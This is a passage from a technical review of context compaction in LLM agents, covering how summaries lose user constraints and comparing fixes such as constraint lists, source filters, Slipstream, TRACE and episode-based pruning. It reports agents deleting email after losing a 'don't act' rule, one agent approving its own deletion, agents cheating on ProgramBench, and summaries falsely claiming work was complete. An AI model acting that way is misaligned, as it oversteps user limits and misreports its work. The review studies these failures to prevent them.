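The summary kept the constraint in only 25 of the 100 sessions, although its prompt included a heading for constraints and preferences. The agent deleted email in 28 of the 75 sessions where the constraint was missing, and in 2 of the 25 where it was kept. The sessions are not fully independent, because they branch from only 20 runs, each continued with five different phrases. No group continued past 100,000 tokens with the full history, so some of the deletions may have happened because the agent was nearing the end of the inbox, when deleting is the obvious next step.

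Restating the constraint helped but didn't solve the problem. In one of the 13 failures, the agent wrote its own approval and then deleted an email. In another, it asked for confirmation and called the delete tool at the same time. In the example Wang and colleagues print, the summary had changed the task from suggesting deletions to making them, and a reminder about the constraint doesn't correct that change. The delete tool also worked without user approval. If the program had required a user message before each deletion, the agent could have lost the constraint without doing damage.

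Wang and colleagues built a benchmark, CONPACT, to measure the loss more widely. They wrote 15 constraints, such as "Don't send any messages or emails on my behalf", and collected three kinds of long history, from tool-using agents, web research and ordinary chat. They added each constraint to the first user message of 50 histories of each kind, which gives 750 cases per kind for most summarisers. A second model judged whether each summary still contained the constraint, and it agreed with a human annotator on all 50 cases they checked.

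| Summariser and prompt | Tool use | Research | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B, Anthropic's prompt | 2.1% | 1.1% | 3.3% |
| GPT-OSS 120B, Anthropic's prompt | 18.5% | 8.4% | 1.3% |
| GPT-OSS 120B, OpenClaw's prompt | 36.3% | 19.6% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, Anthropic's prompt | 53.7% | 26.0% | 28.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, OpenClaw's prompt | 88.4% | 98.0% | 6.7% |

Wang and colleagues give an overall average of 17%, but this includes two methods that don't write summaries and kept almost nothing. The range matters more, since retention with the same model and prompt was 98% in research histories and under 7% in chat histories. The chat histories average 257 user messages and combine about 128 separate conversations, so a summariser might reasonably have treated an early constraint as part of a finished conversation. The research histories, which have a single user message, are closer to most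 agents' work. GPT-5.4-mini was also tested on longer histories, of 220,000 tokens, and on at most 300 cases of each kind.

Constraints were more likely to survive in shorter histories and when they came later. With GPT-OSS 120B and OpenClaw's prompt, retention in the tool-use histories rose from 36% for a constraint in the first message to 57% in the middle and 80% in the last. The default position, the first message, is therefore the worst one for surviving summarisation, but some programs protect it. Hermes always keeps the first exchange, so an agent running in it would not have lost these constraints, though an instruction that the user adds halfway through is at greater risk.

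Planted constraints might be easier to overlook than ones that matter to the work, so Wang and colleagues also collected 126 constraints that people had written in real software issues. No summariser kept more than 28.6% of those.

### What a separate list of constraints adds

Wang and colleagues propose storing constraints separately from the summary. After each user message, a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, extracts any instructions that should persist. It stores each one as a single sentence with the user's words that support it, and the program adds the whole list after every summary. The list kept between 90% and 95% of the constraints. On the chat histories, it kept 90%, while a summariser prompted explicitly for constraints kept at most 38%.

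Another test measured whether a model obeyed the constraints. The model had to choose between two responses, one of which broke the constraint, so guessing would score about 50%. GPT-OSS 120B wrote the summaries in this comparison, using OpenClaw's prompt.

| Context | Tool use | Research | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history without the constraint | 46.1% | 49.1% | 51.2% |
| Full history with the constraint | 65.1% | 70.7% | 59.2% |
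| Summary of the history with the constraint | 60.7% | 56.2% | 51.2% |
| Summary with the constraint added at the end | 98.4% | 96.1% | 95.1% |

The model often ignored the constraint even when it had the full history, presumably because the instruction was about 100,000 tokens back, so compaction is only part of the problem. Listing old instructions at the end of the context helps because it puts them close to the next decision, and it might also help an agent that never compacts.

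The list kept constraints on actions less often than any other kind, at 88% on average, even though these are the ones that prevent unwanted emails and deletions. The published results include how many planted constraints the small model finds, but not how many it adds that the user never gave. Its prompt also says to skip instructions that apply only to the current task. The model could easily treat "Don't act until I tell you to" as one of those, and Wang and colleagues didn't test the extractor on the inbox.

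The more serious gap is that the published procedure only adds constraints and filters out duplicates. Wang and colleagues define a constraint as lasting until the user revises or revokes it or its scope ends. If the user says "You can send reminders without asking me now", the old rule about asking first stays on the list beside the new one, with no indication of which applies.

### Keeping the user's words

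Storing the user's messages word for word prevents paraphrase errors in the record, although an agent can still follow a misleading to-do instead, as in Min and Chen's movie-list example. Copying them also takes little space, because users usually write much less than tools return. In Hermes's default mode, as documented by Nous Research, the summary quotes real user messages, newest first, until a budget runs out. In a very long session, early instructions would be among the first left out, unless they were in the opening exchange, which Hermes protects separately.

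But a list of quotations doesn't show which instructions still apply. Consider these messages to the invoice agent:

| No. | The user's words | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Chase the late payments, but show me each email before you send it." | Request open; constraint active |
| 2 | "Start with invoice 1042." | Superseded by 3 |
| 3 | "Leave 1042 alone, they're disputing it." | Active |
| 4 | "The email to Hartley is fine, send it." | Used at 11:20 |

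A new message may change only part of an earlier instruction, so the agent can't simply let the newest message override all earlier ones. Message 3 cancels message 2 and removes one invoice from message 1, but the other late payments still need chasing. Message 4 permits one email, and the constraint in message 1 still applies to all the others. An agent that read message 4 as general permission would start sending emails the user hadn't seen.

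The program should therefore keep the text of a plan or instruction unchanged and store its status separately, with a link to the later message or event that changed it. A language model will usually judge whether a new message replaces an old one, and it can get this wrong. Keeping the link and the original words makes it possible to find and reverse the mistake. When the scope of an instruction is unclear, the agent should ask the user before doing anything it can't undo.

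Some messages, such as "Go ahead", make sense only alongside the agent's question, so Wang and colleagues give their extractor the preceding assistant message. Only the user's own messages belong in the list of user instructions. A client's email saying "Please cancel the invoice" is an observation about what the client wants. The program has a record of which messages came from the user and can fill in the source field itself, so an approval that the agent wrote for itself would never count as the user's.

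### The notice before a Hermes summary

Hermes puts a notice at the top of each summary telling the agent to treat the summary as background and respond only to the latest user message that comes after it. Without this notice, the agent may mistake an old request quoted in the summary for a new one and carry it out again. It may also return to work that the user has cancelled. For example, if the user's last message was "Stop, just check what you've done so far", the agent should ignore an old list of next steps.

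The notice is hard to word, and the developers have rewritten it at least twice. In an early version, they told the agent both to resume the active task described in the summary and to respond only to the latest message. The replacement let the agent use the summary if the latest message was consistent with that task, but old work could then restart whenever the topics overlapped. In a later version, they tell the agent to discard unfinished items unless these are explicitly requested in the latest message.

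That protects the user from stale work, but it can also make the agent drop valid work. Suppose the user asks the invoice agent to email reminders to 12 clients, and after the seventh email asks "What's the balance on invoice 1042?" The program then compacts the history. An agent that follows the notice will answer the question and stop, because the latest message doesn't mention the other five clients. The user never cancelled those reminders, and may not find out for weeks that they didn't go out.

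The notice is even less suited to a single long task. If the user has written only one message, that message is in the protected opening, before the summary, so the agent may have no later message to respond to.

No published test seems to isolate the effect of such a notice. Agents with the Hermes prompt did worse on AppWorld than agents with OpenClaw's, but the two prompts differ in many other ways. Nous Research reports that its current mode keeps about 49,000 tokens of a 500,000-token session, compared with about 162,000 in the older mode, and that the agent recalls more when it can also search the old transcript. These results concern what the agent can remember, not whether it acts on the right requests. The closest evidence comes from the inbox experiment, where restating a constraint cut the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13. But that reminder named one rule, and a general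 warning about the whole summary may well work differently.

A direct test would continue the same sessions from the same summaries with and without the notice. Half the sessions should contain a request that the user had cancelled and half a request that was still open, because an agent that ignored every old request would score perfectly on the cancelled ones. A third version could leave out the notice and give the status of each request in the summary instead. With those statuses, the invoice agent could answer the question about the balance and then email the other five clients.

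## Checking a summary before the agent relies on it

A program can check the summary before the agent uses it, by comparing the summary's entries with the tool outputs or with what the agent does next. This is an alternative to relying on a notice like the one in Hermes. Developers can also use such comparisons to improve the summariser's prompt, or they can omit the summariser and have the program remove old history piece by piece.

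### Deleting entries without a source

Min and Chen built a filter, which they call source-judged compaction, that runs each time the summariser finishes:

1. It splits the summary into entries, one per bullet point.
2. For each entry, it searches the environment outputs for matching words, takes the three best passages and pools them with those for the other entries.
3. It sends Jev the entries, the pooled passages, the previous summary, the latest interaction and the task in one request. For each entry, Jev returns the probability that it contains any sourced information, as in the analysis of OpenClaw's summaries.
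4. It deletes every entry that scores below 0.5 and leaves the others exactly as the summariser wrote them.

In the invoice task, the check should keep "Invoice 1042 unpaid, three weeks overdue" and delete "The client has probably forgotten", which is a guess. The agent and the next summariser both get the filtered summary, so a guess deleted at the first compaction can't be mistaken for a supported entry at the second.

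Min and Chen ran every task three times and counted the tasks the agent solved in all three runs. Besides AppWorld, they used OfficeBench, a set of 95 office tasks with documents, spreadsheets and email.

| Benchmark and model | Full history | Summary | Filtered summary | Change in average success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld, GPT-5.6 Luna | 78.6% | 64.3% | 73.2% | +5.3 points |
| AppWorld, MiniMax-M3 | 73.8% | 55.4% | 62.5% | +3.2 points |
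| OfficeBench, GPT-5.6 Luna | 75.8% | 68.4% | 73.7% | +1.1 points |
| OfficeBench, MiniMax-M3 | 72.6% | 74.7% | 76.8% | −1.0 point |

The filter raised the share of tasks solved in every one of the three runs by 8.9, 7.1, 5.3 and 2.1 percentage points in the four settings. The first gain is 15 tasks out of 168, but the last is two out of 95 and could easily be chance. In that last setting, average success across the runs fell by a percentage point. The filter had little harm to correct there, because the agent already did better with unfiltered summaries than with its full history.

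The filter's judge costs less than $0.002 per task, and the agent and summariser together used 1% to 8% fewer tokens because the summaries were shorter.

About 60% of the deleted entries came from two sections, open to-dos and pending user asks. A much simpler program could delete both sections without a judge, and Min and Chen don't report a test of that, or of deleting the same number of entries at random. The closest thing to such a control is a version in which the summariser judged its own entries. It deleted a similar share of them, but did worse than no filter at all in three of the four settings:

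| Benchmark and model | No filter | Summariser as judge | Jev as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld, GPT-5.6 Luna | 64.3% | 75.6% | 73.2% |
| AppWorld, MiniMax-M3 | 55.4% | 50.0% | 62.5% |
| OfficeBench, GPT-5.6 Luna | 68.4% | 60.0% | 73.7% |
| OfficeBench, MiniMax-M3 | 74.7% | 70.5% | 76.8% |

So it matters which entries the filter deletes. Min and Chen attribute the difference to consistency. When they sent the same 40 requests five times, the summariser changed its answer on 8.6% of entries and Jev on 2.1%. But those requests came from AppWorld with GPT-5.6 Luna, the one setting where the summariser was the better judge, so inconsistency can't be the whole explanation.

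### Why a source check is not a truth check

The filter's main limit is that supported entries in the annotated sample were correct only slightly more often than unsupported ones (92.2% and 90.6%). Min and Chen also tested whether Jev's source score ranks correct entries above incorrect ones. It got 0.444, on a measure where a perfect ranking gets 1 and a random one 0.5. When they asked Jev directly whether each entry was correct, the ranking improved to 0.733. That estimate is rough because so few entries in the sample were incorrect.

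The filter helps even though most of what it deletes is correct, probably because deleting a correct to-do does little harm when the agent can work it out again. In both benchmarks, the user's single instruction stays in the context, so the agent can reread it. A wrong to-do does more harm, because the agent may carry it out. This explanation fits the habit-log task, where the agent got the entry right once the filter had removed the summariser's misreading. But it doesn't explain every gain. Min and Chen looked at ten AppWorld tasks that the agent always solved with the filter and failed at least twice without it, and traced the failure to an unsupported entry in only four.

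The judge's question also lets some errors through. The filter would probably keep all of "Invoice 1042 is still unpaid, so the client has forgotten it", including the guess about the client, because the line contains an observed fact. It could also keep "Reminder about invoice 1042 sent to accounts@hartley.example" even if the email tool had timed out, because the invoice number and address come from tool outputs.

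Other deletions do harm. In one AppWorld task, the filter removed the summariser's note that a text message should go only to newly registered recipients. GPT-5.6 Luna recovered the restriction from the task instruction, but MiniMax-M3 didn't and failed in two of three runs.

A typed format would keep such a note and label it "inference, from the task instruction". It would also keep "Phone the client on Tuesday" as a plan owned by the agent, whereas the filter may delete that entry because no tool returned it. The risk is greater in a conversation with several user messages. If the user's second message is "Show me each email before you send it", no environment output contains that rule, so the filter could delete it from the summary after the original message is gone. Min and Chen acknowledge that user messages would have to count as sources in such conversations, but they haven't tested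 this. They also haven't compared deleting entries with labelling them, so it is unknown whether an agent would be cautious enough with a labelled guess.

### Testing a summary against the agent's next steps

A filter that only deletes can't restore what the summariser left out. Detecting an omission requires knowing what the agent will need, which is still unknown at the moment of compaction. *Slipstream*, from a group at Princeton, avoids this problem by letting the agent continue with its old context while the summariser works. By the time the summary is ready, the agent has taken an average of 2.1 more steps in web searches and 3.7 in coding. The summary didn't influence those steps, so a judge can use them to test it.

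The judge, a language model, reads the summary and the new steps. It checks whether the summary supports the plan the agent is following and contains the facts that the agent's reasoning and tool calls rely on. If the summary passes, the program adds the new steps to it word for word, and the agent continues from there. If it fails, the judge identifies the problem, and the program repairs that part of the summary before the agent uses it.

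In one search, the agent had three candidates for a first name. It had partly verified Tom but hadn't checked Declan or Brian. The summary listed only Declan and Brian as awaiting verification, and the agent never returned to Tom, the right answer. With its old context, the agent would have continued to verify Tom, and a judge could have noticed that the summary omitted that name.

The group tested two open models, Qwen3.5-9B and Seed-OSS-36B, each at three compaction thresholds per benchmark. The baseline was ordinary compaction, where the agent waits for the summary and always accepts it.

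| Benchmark and model | Ordinary compaction | Slipstream | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, Qwen3.5-9B | 20.4–23.4% | 29.2–30.8% | 6.4–8.8 |
| SWE-bench Verified, Seed-OSS-36B | 29.6–38.0% | 35.8–40.6% | 2.6–6.6 |
| BrowseComp, Qwen3.5-9B | 52.7–55.3% | 57.3–58.0% | 2.7–4.6 |
| BrowseComp, Seed-OSS-36B | 46.7–52.0% | 48.7–53.3% | 1.3–3.4 |

Runs also finished 11% to 40% sooner, since the agent no longer had to wait. *Slipstream* gives no error margins for these scores. The BrowseComp scores are all multiples of 1/150, so the smallest gain may be two questions. Still, Slipstream did better in all twelve comparisons, which would be unlikely if the checks did nothing.

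Another experiment tested whether the gain in accuracy came from checking summaries or from letting the agent keep working during compaction. On SWE-bench with Qwen3.5-9B, a version that let the agent continue but accepted every summary scored about the same as ordinary compaction, so the gain seems to come from the judge. The judge needn't be a strong model, since judges with two or three billion parameters raised success by 4.8 to 9.8 points.

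The judge rejected only 5.4% to 8.5% of coding summaries and 1.0% to 3.5% of search summaries. If a coding run includes five compactions and the judge rejects 8% of summaries, about a third of runs contain a repair (1 − 0.92⁵ ≈ 34%). An 8.8-point gain would then require roughly a quarter of those runs to change from failure to success. That is a large share, but it is plausible if a few compactions cause most of the harm. *Adapting Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents with Counterfactual Continuations* found such a pattern on AppWorld, where 11 of 197 compactions lowered the agent's chance of success by more than 50 percentage points.

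The judge never receives the old history, so it can detect an invented detail only if the detail conflicts with the next steps. It also treats those steps as correct, so if they assume that the client has forgotten the bill, a summary containing the same guess will pass.

The short window is the most serious problem for actions with side effects. Suppose the agent emailed the client a reminder about invoice 1042 an hour ago and is now working on another account. Its next three steps don't involve that invoice, so a summary that omits the reminder passes both checks, and the agent may later send the client a second one.

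The scoring is lenient too. The judge rates each check from 0 to 10, and the program accepts an average of 7. A summary that scores 10 for the plan and 4 for the facts passes, even though the judge's instructions describe a 4 as missing key information that could cause confusion.

### Do summaries leave out too much or add too much?

*Slipstream* reports that omissions account for roughly 90% of failures. Min and Chen traced 25 of 35 failed runs to the agent acting on an entry that the tool outputs either didn't support or contradicted. A developer would make summaries longer based on the first figure but cut them based on the second.

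The tasks explain only part of the difference. An agent can look up lost information in AppWorld more easily than it can reconstruct a web search, but coding agents can also reread files, and coding makes up half of the *Slipstream* experiments.

Differences between the models probably matter less. Chen and colleagues used much stronger agents than *Slipstream* did, and nearly all their failed continuations included attempts to recover earlier information, so omissions evidently remain common with strong models. The smaller models in *Slipstream* may still forget more, and GPT-5.6 Luna may plan more. No experiment has run both sets of models on the same tasks with the same summary prompt, so the effect of the model is still uncertain.

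The studies differ most in how they attribute failures. Min and Chen looked for a summary entry behind each failing action, so their method can't identify a missing fact as the cause. If the agent failed because the summary left something out, they count the run as unrelated to the summary or, if the agent was also following an entry, attribute the failure to that entry. *Slipstream* doesn't describe how its researchers sorted failures or how many they examined, so its 90% figure is hard to assess.

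Many errors also fit both descriptions. Min and Chen count the movie-list error as a rewritten constraint, but it could equally count as an omission, because the summariser dropped the user's condition. In the search for the first name, the summary omitted Tom, but the agent also followed an entry that accurately listed Declan and Brian. Min and Chen's protocol would count the failing action as carrying out a supported entry.

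The two findings therefore conflict less than they seem to, and neither justifies addressing only one kind of error. To find out how common each kind is, researchers would need to apply both protocols to the same failed runs and ask separately what the agent would have done if the missing fact had been present.

### Improving the summariser's prompt

Slipstream checks each summary while the agent works. TRACE, the method in *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents*, runs tests beforehand and uses the results to rewrite the prompt. It builds on the paper's comparison of blocked and repeated actions from the same state, with and without the new summary.

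TRACE turns that comparison into a score for a summary s:

Q(s) = E[G(before)] − E[G(after s)]

G is the number of actions in a short continuation that return an error or repeat an earlier call, and E is the average over several continuations. If the agent takes an average of 0.4 such actions with the old context and 1.1 with the new summary, the summary scores −0.7. The subtraction keeps errors that the agent would make anyway from lowering the summary's score.

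The method then works as follows:

1. The researchers choose 12 compactions from training runs, covering different kinds of error.
2. The summariser writes three summaries for each, and TRACE keeps the best and the worst.
3. A language model receives the 12 pairs, the current prompt and the agent's own instructions. It learns which summary in each pair is better but not why, and writes five new prompts.
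4. The agent works through a separate set of development tasks twice with each prompt. The winner is the prompt with which it solves the most tasks in both runs.

With the new prompt, MiniMax-M3 solved 67.3% of AppWorld's test tasks in both of two runs, up from 59.5%. With the full history, it solved 77.4%. The researchers then tried the same prompt with Kimi-K2.7-Code, which they had not used to design it. That model's share rose from 33.3% to 79.2%, above the 73.8% it solved with the full history.

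The prompt's gain of 46 points on a new model, compared with 8 on the original, suggests that it does more than improve record keeping. It also contains a lot of advice about AppWorld, for example that "friends" and "family" mean phone contacts, that the agent must pass an access token with every authenticated call, and that it must end each task with a completion call. The summariser can copy this advice into every summary, whereas an agent with the full history sees it only in its opening instructions, if at all. The results therefore don't show how well the prompt would work with a different set of apps.

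The score also has the gap that Min, Wu and colleagues warned about. If a summary wrongly records a reminder as sent, this causes no error or repeated call, so the summary scores well. The new prompt could also make repeated calls more likely, because it has the summariser drop any fact that no later step will use. That is reasonable for a task that ends after 20 steps, but an agent that chases invoices for months may need the record of a reminder long after it seemed unnecessary.

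Their later method, PAIR, described in *Adapting Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents with Counterfactual Continuations*, closes part of the gap by running both continuations to the end of the task and comparing how often they succeed and how many steps they take. A false "reminder sent" lowers the score if the task's evaluator detects the missing email. With GPT-5.6 Luna, PAIR raised the share of AppWorld tasks solved in all three runs from 68.5% to 79.8%, about level with the 78.6% achieved with the full history. On τ²-Bench Retail, a customer service simulation, the share rose from 55.0% to 62.5%, well below the full history's 72.5%.

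Both methods need an environment that researchers can restore, because every continuation actually carries out its actions. They can therefore run in a simulated mailbox but not in a firm's real one. PAIR also depends on its evaluator. If the evaluator doesn't count payments, a run in which the agent pays someone twice can still pass.

### Removing old history without a summariser

*Beyond Compaction* (Semenov and Dorofeev, 2026) describes a system, Context Window Lifecycle, that avoids summaries almost entirely. The agent divides its work into labelled episodes as it goes, and a fixed procedure removes old episodes when the context gets too long.

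An *exploratory* episode gathers information, and an *action* episode changes something. When the agent ends an exploratory episode, it writes a short description of what it learned. When it starts an action episode, it names the exploratory episodes that the action depends on. The invoice agent might open an exploratory episode called "check-ledger", then an action episode called "remind-1042" that depends on it.

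If the context exceeds its budget, the program repeats these steps until it fits:

1. It lists the finished episodes, leaving out any exploratory episode that a remaining action episode depends on.
2. It picks the oldest action episode on the list, or the oldest exploratory one if there are no action episodes.
3. It removes content from that episode in stages: the model's reasoning (for exploratory episodes only), long search results, file contents and command outputs, and finally the whole episode. It stops as soon as the context fits.

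The program never removes the user's messages or the opening prompt, so an instruction such as "Show me each email before you send it" survives. It removes text without using a model, so the removal can't add false statements. The descriptions are an exception to the rule against summaries, because the agent writes them and they are meant to outlast the episode. The agent could put a guess in a description, but it writes each one while the evidence is still in its context, so it is better placed than a summariser working many steps later.

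Semenov and Dorofeev tested the system with GPT-5.4 and a budget of 80,000 tokens. The agent worked through all the tasks of a benchmark in one long session, while the comparison agent got a fresh session for each task.

| Benchmark | One long session | Fresh session per task |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, 89 tasks | 68.25% | 68.40% |
| SWE-bench Lite, 50 tasks | 43.00% | 40.00% |
| Recovery-Bench | 66.80% | 69.75% |
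| LongCLI-Bench | 20.00% | 20.00% |

Accuracy barely changed over the Terminal-Bench session, which processed more than 80 million tokens. But the tasks were independent, so the agent didn't need to remember earlier ones, and a comparison agent that forgot everything between tasks did equally well. The experiment shows that the leftover history did little harm, but it didn't test whether the program kept what the agent needed. It also had no comparison group with ordinary summaries, and on the shorter benchmarks the agent rarely filled its budget.

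In a case study that comes closer to a real test, the agent had to add a new system call to the Linux kernel and then expose its output through a second interface. With ordinary compaction, the summary described what the system call did but omitted details of the code, so the agent had to search for them again. Context Window Lifecycle kept those details, and it cost 23% less across this and two other projects. However, each project ran only once per method, and the agent with Context Window Lifecycle later got stuck in a loop and needed human help.

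The system relies on the agent's labels, so if the agent labels an exploratory episode as an action, the program removes it too early. Semenov and Dorofeev also observed that the agent sometimes rushed its exploration or revisited old material, perhaps because the labelling distracted it, though they couldn't establish the cause.

The order of removal is a bigger concern for an agent with side effects. The program removes action episodes first because their effects persist in the environment. That works for code, because edited files stay on disk and the program shows the agent the current state of the repository at every turn. A sent email also persists, but in the client's inbox, where the agent doesn't see it. In the invoice task, the program would remove "remind-1042" before "check-ledger", leaving the agent with an unpaid invoice and no record of the reminder. An agent that sends emails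 or payments would therefore still need a separate effect log.

### What each method can catch

The invoice task includes an example of each kind of error. The table lists each method's expected behavior, based on its design, because no study has tested all four methods on the same errors.

| Error | Source filter | Slipstream | TRACE | Context Window Lifecycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omission: the reminder is missing | No, it only deletes | If the next few steps depend on it | Makes such errors rarer if they cause blocked or repeated actions | Can cause it by removing the action episode |
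| Invention: a phone call that nobody planned | Often | If it conflicts with the next steps | Only if it causes blocked or repeated actions | No summariser to invent it, though a description could |
| Wrong status: "sent" after a timeout | Unlikely if the line has real details | If the next steps deal with that email | No, and the error can improve the score | The timeout stays visible until the program removes it |
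| Wrong inference: the client forgot | Only if the line contains no observed fact | Not if the agent believes it too | Rarely | No |

A program could combine these methods by using a TRACE prompt to write the summary, Slipstream to find omissions and the source filter to find invented content. However, the filter could delete something that Slipstream had just restored, and a wrong status would still often go undetected.

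That error is also the easiest for a program to check for without a model. If the summariser has to cite a log number for every action it lists as done, the program can look up each number and replace "sent" with "outcome unknown" when the log shows a timeout. It can also add any recent side effect the summary leaves out. None of the four methods includes this check.

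## How much better records improve task results

Typed records, action logs and summary checks take work to build, and many agents do well without them. The best evidence for ordinary summaries comes from *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, which compared five compaction methods on tasks that take an agent hours.

### Five compaction methods on long tasks

All the agents ran in the same program, OpenCode, on three benchmarks. In PaperBench, the agent recreates the code behind a machine-learning paper. In ProgramBench, it rebuilds a command-line tool from the documentation and a copy that it can run but not read. In PostTrainBench, it has ten hours to train a small language model to do better on a test. The four models were Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.3-Codex and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Gemini rarely compacted, so the findings come from the other three models.

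In the default method, the model summarises its own work when the context reaches a limit, here 160,000 tokens. The other four methods each made one change to this. The PaperBench scores were:

| Change to the default | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59% | 38% |
| Also clear old tool outputs | About the same | About the same |
| Save the full history to a file | About the same | 24% |
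| Remove the model's reasoning before summarising | 43% | About the same |
| Have a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, write the summary | 43% | 18% |

None of the changes clearly affected Claude Opus 4.6, and no method clearly beat the default on any benchmark. The saved history result is the most informative, because scores didn't rise even though the agent could look up anything the summary had lost.

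The comparison could easily have missed a modest benefit. It covered three papers with two runs each, so every PaperBench score is an average of about six runs. The scores also leave out runs without a valid submission, so a run in which the agent stopped early and declared a program finished when it didn't compile would not count toward the average. Failure rates are reported separately, and no method had a worse rate for every model.

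### Lost rules and unchanged scores

The summaries lost information that the scores didn't measure. ProgramBench's first message contains three rules against cheating: don't copy the original program, don't use the internet, and write an original implementation. OpenCode didn't keep that message after compaction, so a rule survived only if the summariser repeated it. The summariser was instructed to include constraints that should persist, but the first summary of a run omitted about one of the three rules on average, and the tenth omitted about two.

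Part of that rise may come from the mix of models. GPT-5.3-Codex omitted 2.73 rules per summary, GPT-5.4 omitted 1.76 and Claude Opus 4.6 omitted 0.51. Opus also compacted much less often than the other two, so it contributed few of the later summaries. The lost rules can't explain why agents started to cheat, because in these runs the cheating began before the first compaction.

The researchers also examined 44 real coding sessions with Claude Code. They found 269 instructions that still applied at compaction, and the next summary kept 81% of them. It lost only 6% of the instructions about what to build, but 36% of those about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. The researchers measured only whether the summary kept an instruction, not whether the agent later broke it.

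They conclude that current benchmarks make compaction easy because the goal never changes, no user interrupts and the agent's work is saved in files. The invoice agent can't recover the instruction "Leave 1042 alone, they're disputing it" from the ledger. So the scores support using ordinary summaries for work that leaves its progress on disk, but they are much weaker evidence about tasks that involve email, payments or a user who changes their mind.

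### Whether the agent's history predicts harm

If harmful compactions were easy to predict, a program could postpone them instead of changing the summaries. In *Does an Agent's History Tell You When Compaction Will Hurt?*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) tested whether they are, using the 590 AppWorld compactions that Min, Wu and colleagues had replayed with and without the new summary. They called a compaction harmful if the agent's next three actions included more errors and repeated calls with the new summary than without it. By that measure, 344 were harmful, and the average increase across all 590 was 0.35 wasted actions.

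In one case, the agent was going through requests in a payment app. Without the new summary, it wasted none of its first three actions in any of five continuations. With the summary, it hit an error over a missing variable in four of the five continuations and then requested the same page again. In the fifth, it reread a list it had already fetched.

The agent's earlier behaviour only weakly predicted whether a compaction would be harmful. Pakhomov and Nijkamp scored each prediction rule by how often it ranked a harmful compaction above a harmless one. Their best rule scored 0.66, compared with 0.5 for guessing. A second replay of the same compaction scored only 0.72, so some of the harm is random.

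One simple rule for postponing compactions brought only a small gain. It used recent errors and whether the agent had already called a function that writes data. The rule postponed 16% of compactions and avoided 21% of the harmful ones, whereas postponing the same number at random would avoid 16%. It had no advantage when Pakhomov and Nijkamp weighted each compaction by how much harm it did. However, they found that first compactions do more harm than later ones, by about 0.27 wasted actions when they compared compactions within the same task.

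The data come from one model with a 4,096-token window, so prediction may work better with other models or window sizes. On this evidence, though, a developer can't rely on good timing, so every summary has to be good enough to continue from.

### Agents that keep checking a result

Sourati, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Context, Different Agents*, tested a memory format quite close to a typed record. After every step, the agent rewrote a short working memory that listed the goal, the work done, computed values with their evidence, and open items. Seven models used it to answer questions about files, databases and documents, on 1,514 tasks. The researchers grouped the models by how they behaved without it:

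| Behaviour without the memory | Models | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Investigates the data | Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6 Astra | −2.0 points |
| Often answers without looking | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 | +0.3 points |
| Often gives up | Gemini 2.5 Flash, GLM-4.7-Flash | −1.2 points |

Some effects were larger than these averages. GPT-5.4 gained 6.4 points on DataClaw, a set of business questions. The models that often gave up did so less often on the longest tasks, but they lost 8 points on short ones, where there was little history to condense.

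The memory also caused some agents to repeat themselves. For Gemini and GLM, the share of long, repetitive runs rose from 11% to 23%. GPT-5.5 made at least 100 model calls in 42% of its DataClaw runs, compared with none when it kept its full history, and its runs cost eight times as much. On one question about stock exchanges, it had recorded its answer by the ninth call and then took about 300 more actions to verify it.

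The loops had two causes. Gemini and GLM mostly repeated actions to recover something that a rewrite had dropped. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 mostly rechecked values that were still in the memory, which accounted for 81% of their repeats. A better list of facts wouldn't prevent these rechecks, because the agent already had the fact and its evidence but didn't treat the question as settled. An entry recording the check, with its time and result, might help, but Sourati and colleagues didn't test one.

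They compared this memory with the full history, not a plain summary, so the results provide little evidence about the format's effect. Most agents also compact their history far less often than after every step, so a summariser has fewer chances to lose information.

### What training the summariser achieves

A better summariser can improve task results without any change to the summary format. *CompactionRL* includes a test in which GLM-4.7-Flash did all the coding and different models wrote the summaries. On 200 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, GLM-4.7-Flash solved 49.0% with summaries by Qwen3-30B-A3B, 50.5% with its own, and 55.5% with summaries by Qwen3.5-27B. The 6.5-point range amounts to 13 tasks and is smaller than the 22.5-point gap between the best and worst summarisers in CompAct-Bench. Some of the gain may not come from more accurate records, because a stronger summariser can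 also diagnose the problem in the code and include the diagnosis in the summary.

The researchers then trained agents with reinforcement learning, rewarding them for solving the task. They trained one version only to continue from summaries, and the other to write the summaries as well.

| Model and benchmark | Before training | Trained to continue | Trained to continue and summarise |
|---|---|---|---|
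| GLM-4.5-Air, SWE-bench Verified | 59.8% | 64.5% | 66.4% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash, SWE-bench Verified | 50.5% | 54.5% | 56.0% |
| GLM-4.5-Air, Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 21.3% | 21.7% | 26.2% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash, Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 13.5% | 12.4% | 20.2% |

Most of the gain on SWE-bench Verified came from learning to work with summaries, while nearly all of the gain on Terminal-Bench came from learning to write them. However, 4.5 points on Terminal-Bench is only about four tasks.

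Claude Opus 5 also graded the summaries from 0 to 5. The fully trained agent averaged 3.52, compared with 3.30 for an agent trained without compaction, a difference of 0.22 with a margin of error of 0.20. Some of the weaker summaries claimed that the work was complete because tests had passed, although the code still broke an explicit requirement. Others mistook a temporary debugging change for the final solution. In one run, the summary reported an old database failure as the current test result, although a later test had succeeded, and the agent kept debugging a problem that no longer existed. Timestamps would have shown that the later result replaced the earlier one.

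Task success is a distant signal for a summary, because many other decisions come between the two. Jiang, Brbic and Moor (2026), in *RECAP*, added a more direct one, based on how much the summary changes the agent's behaviour:

distortion = Σ KL( π(· | summary, s) ‖ π(· | full history, s) )

Here π gives the agent's probabilities for the next token, and s is everything that has happened since the compaction. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are and is zero if they are identical. The sum covers every token the agent writes until the next compaction or the end of the task. Training uses the distortion both to reward summaries that cause little of it and to move the agent's later actions closer to what it would have done with its full history.

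| Training signal | BrowseComp-Plus | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Task success only | 58.2% | 46.8% |
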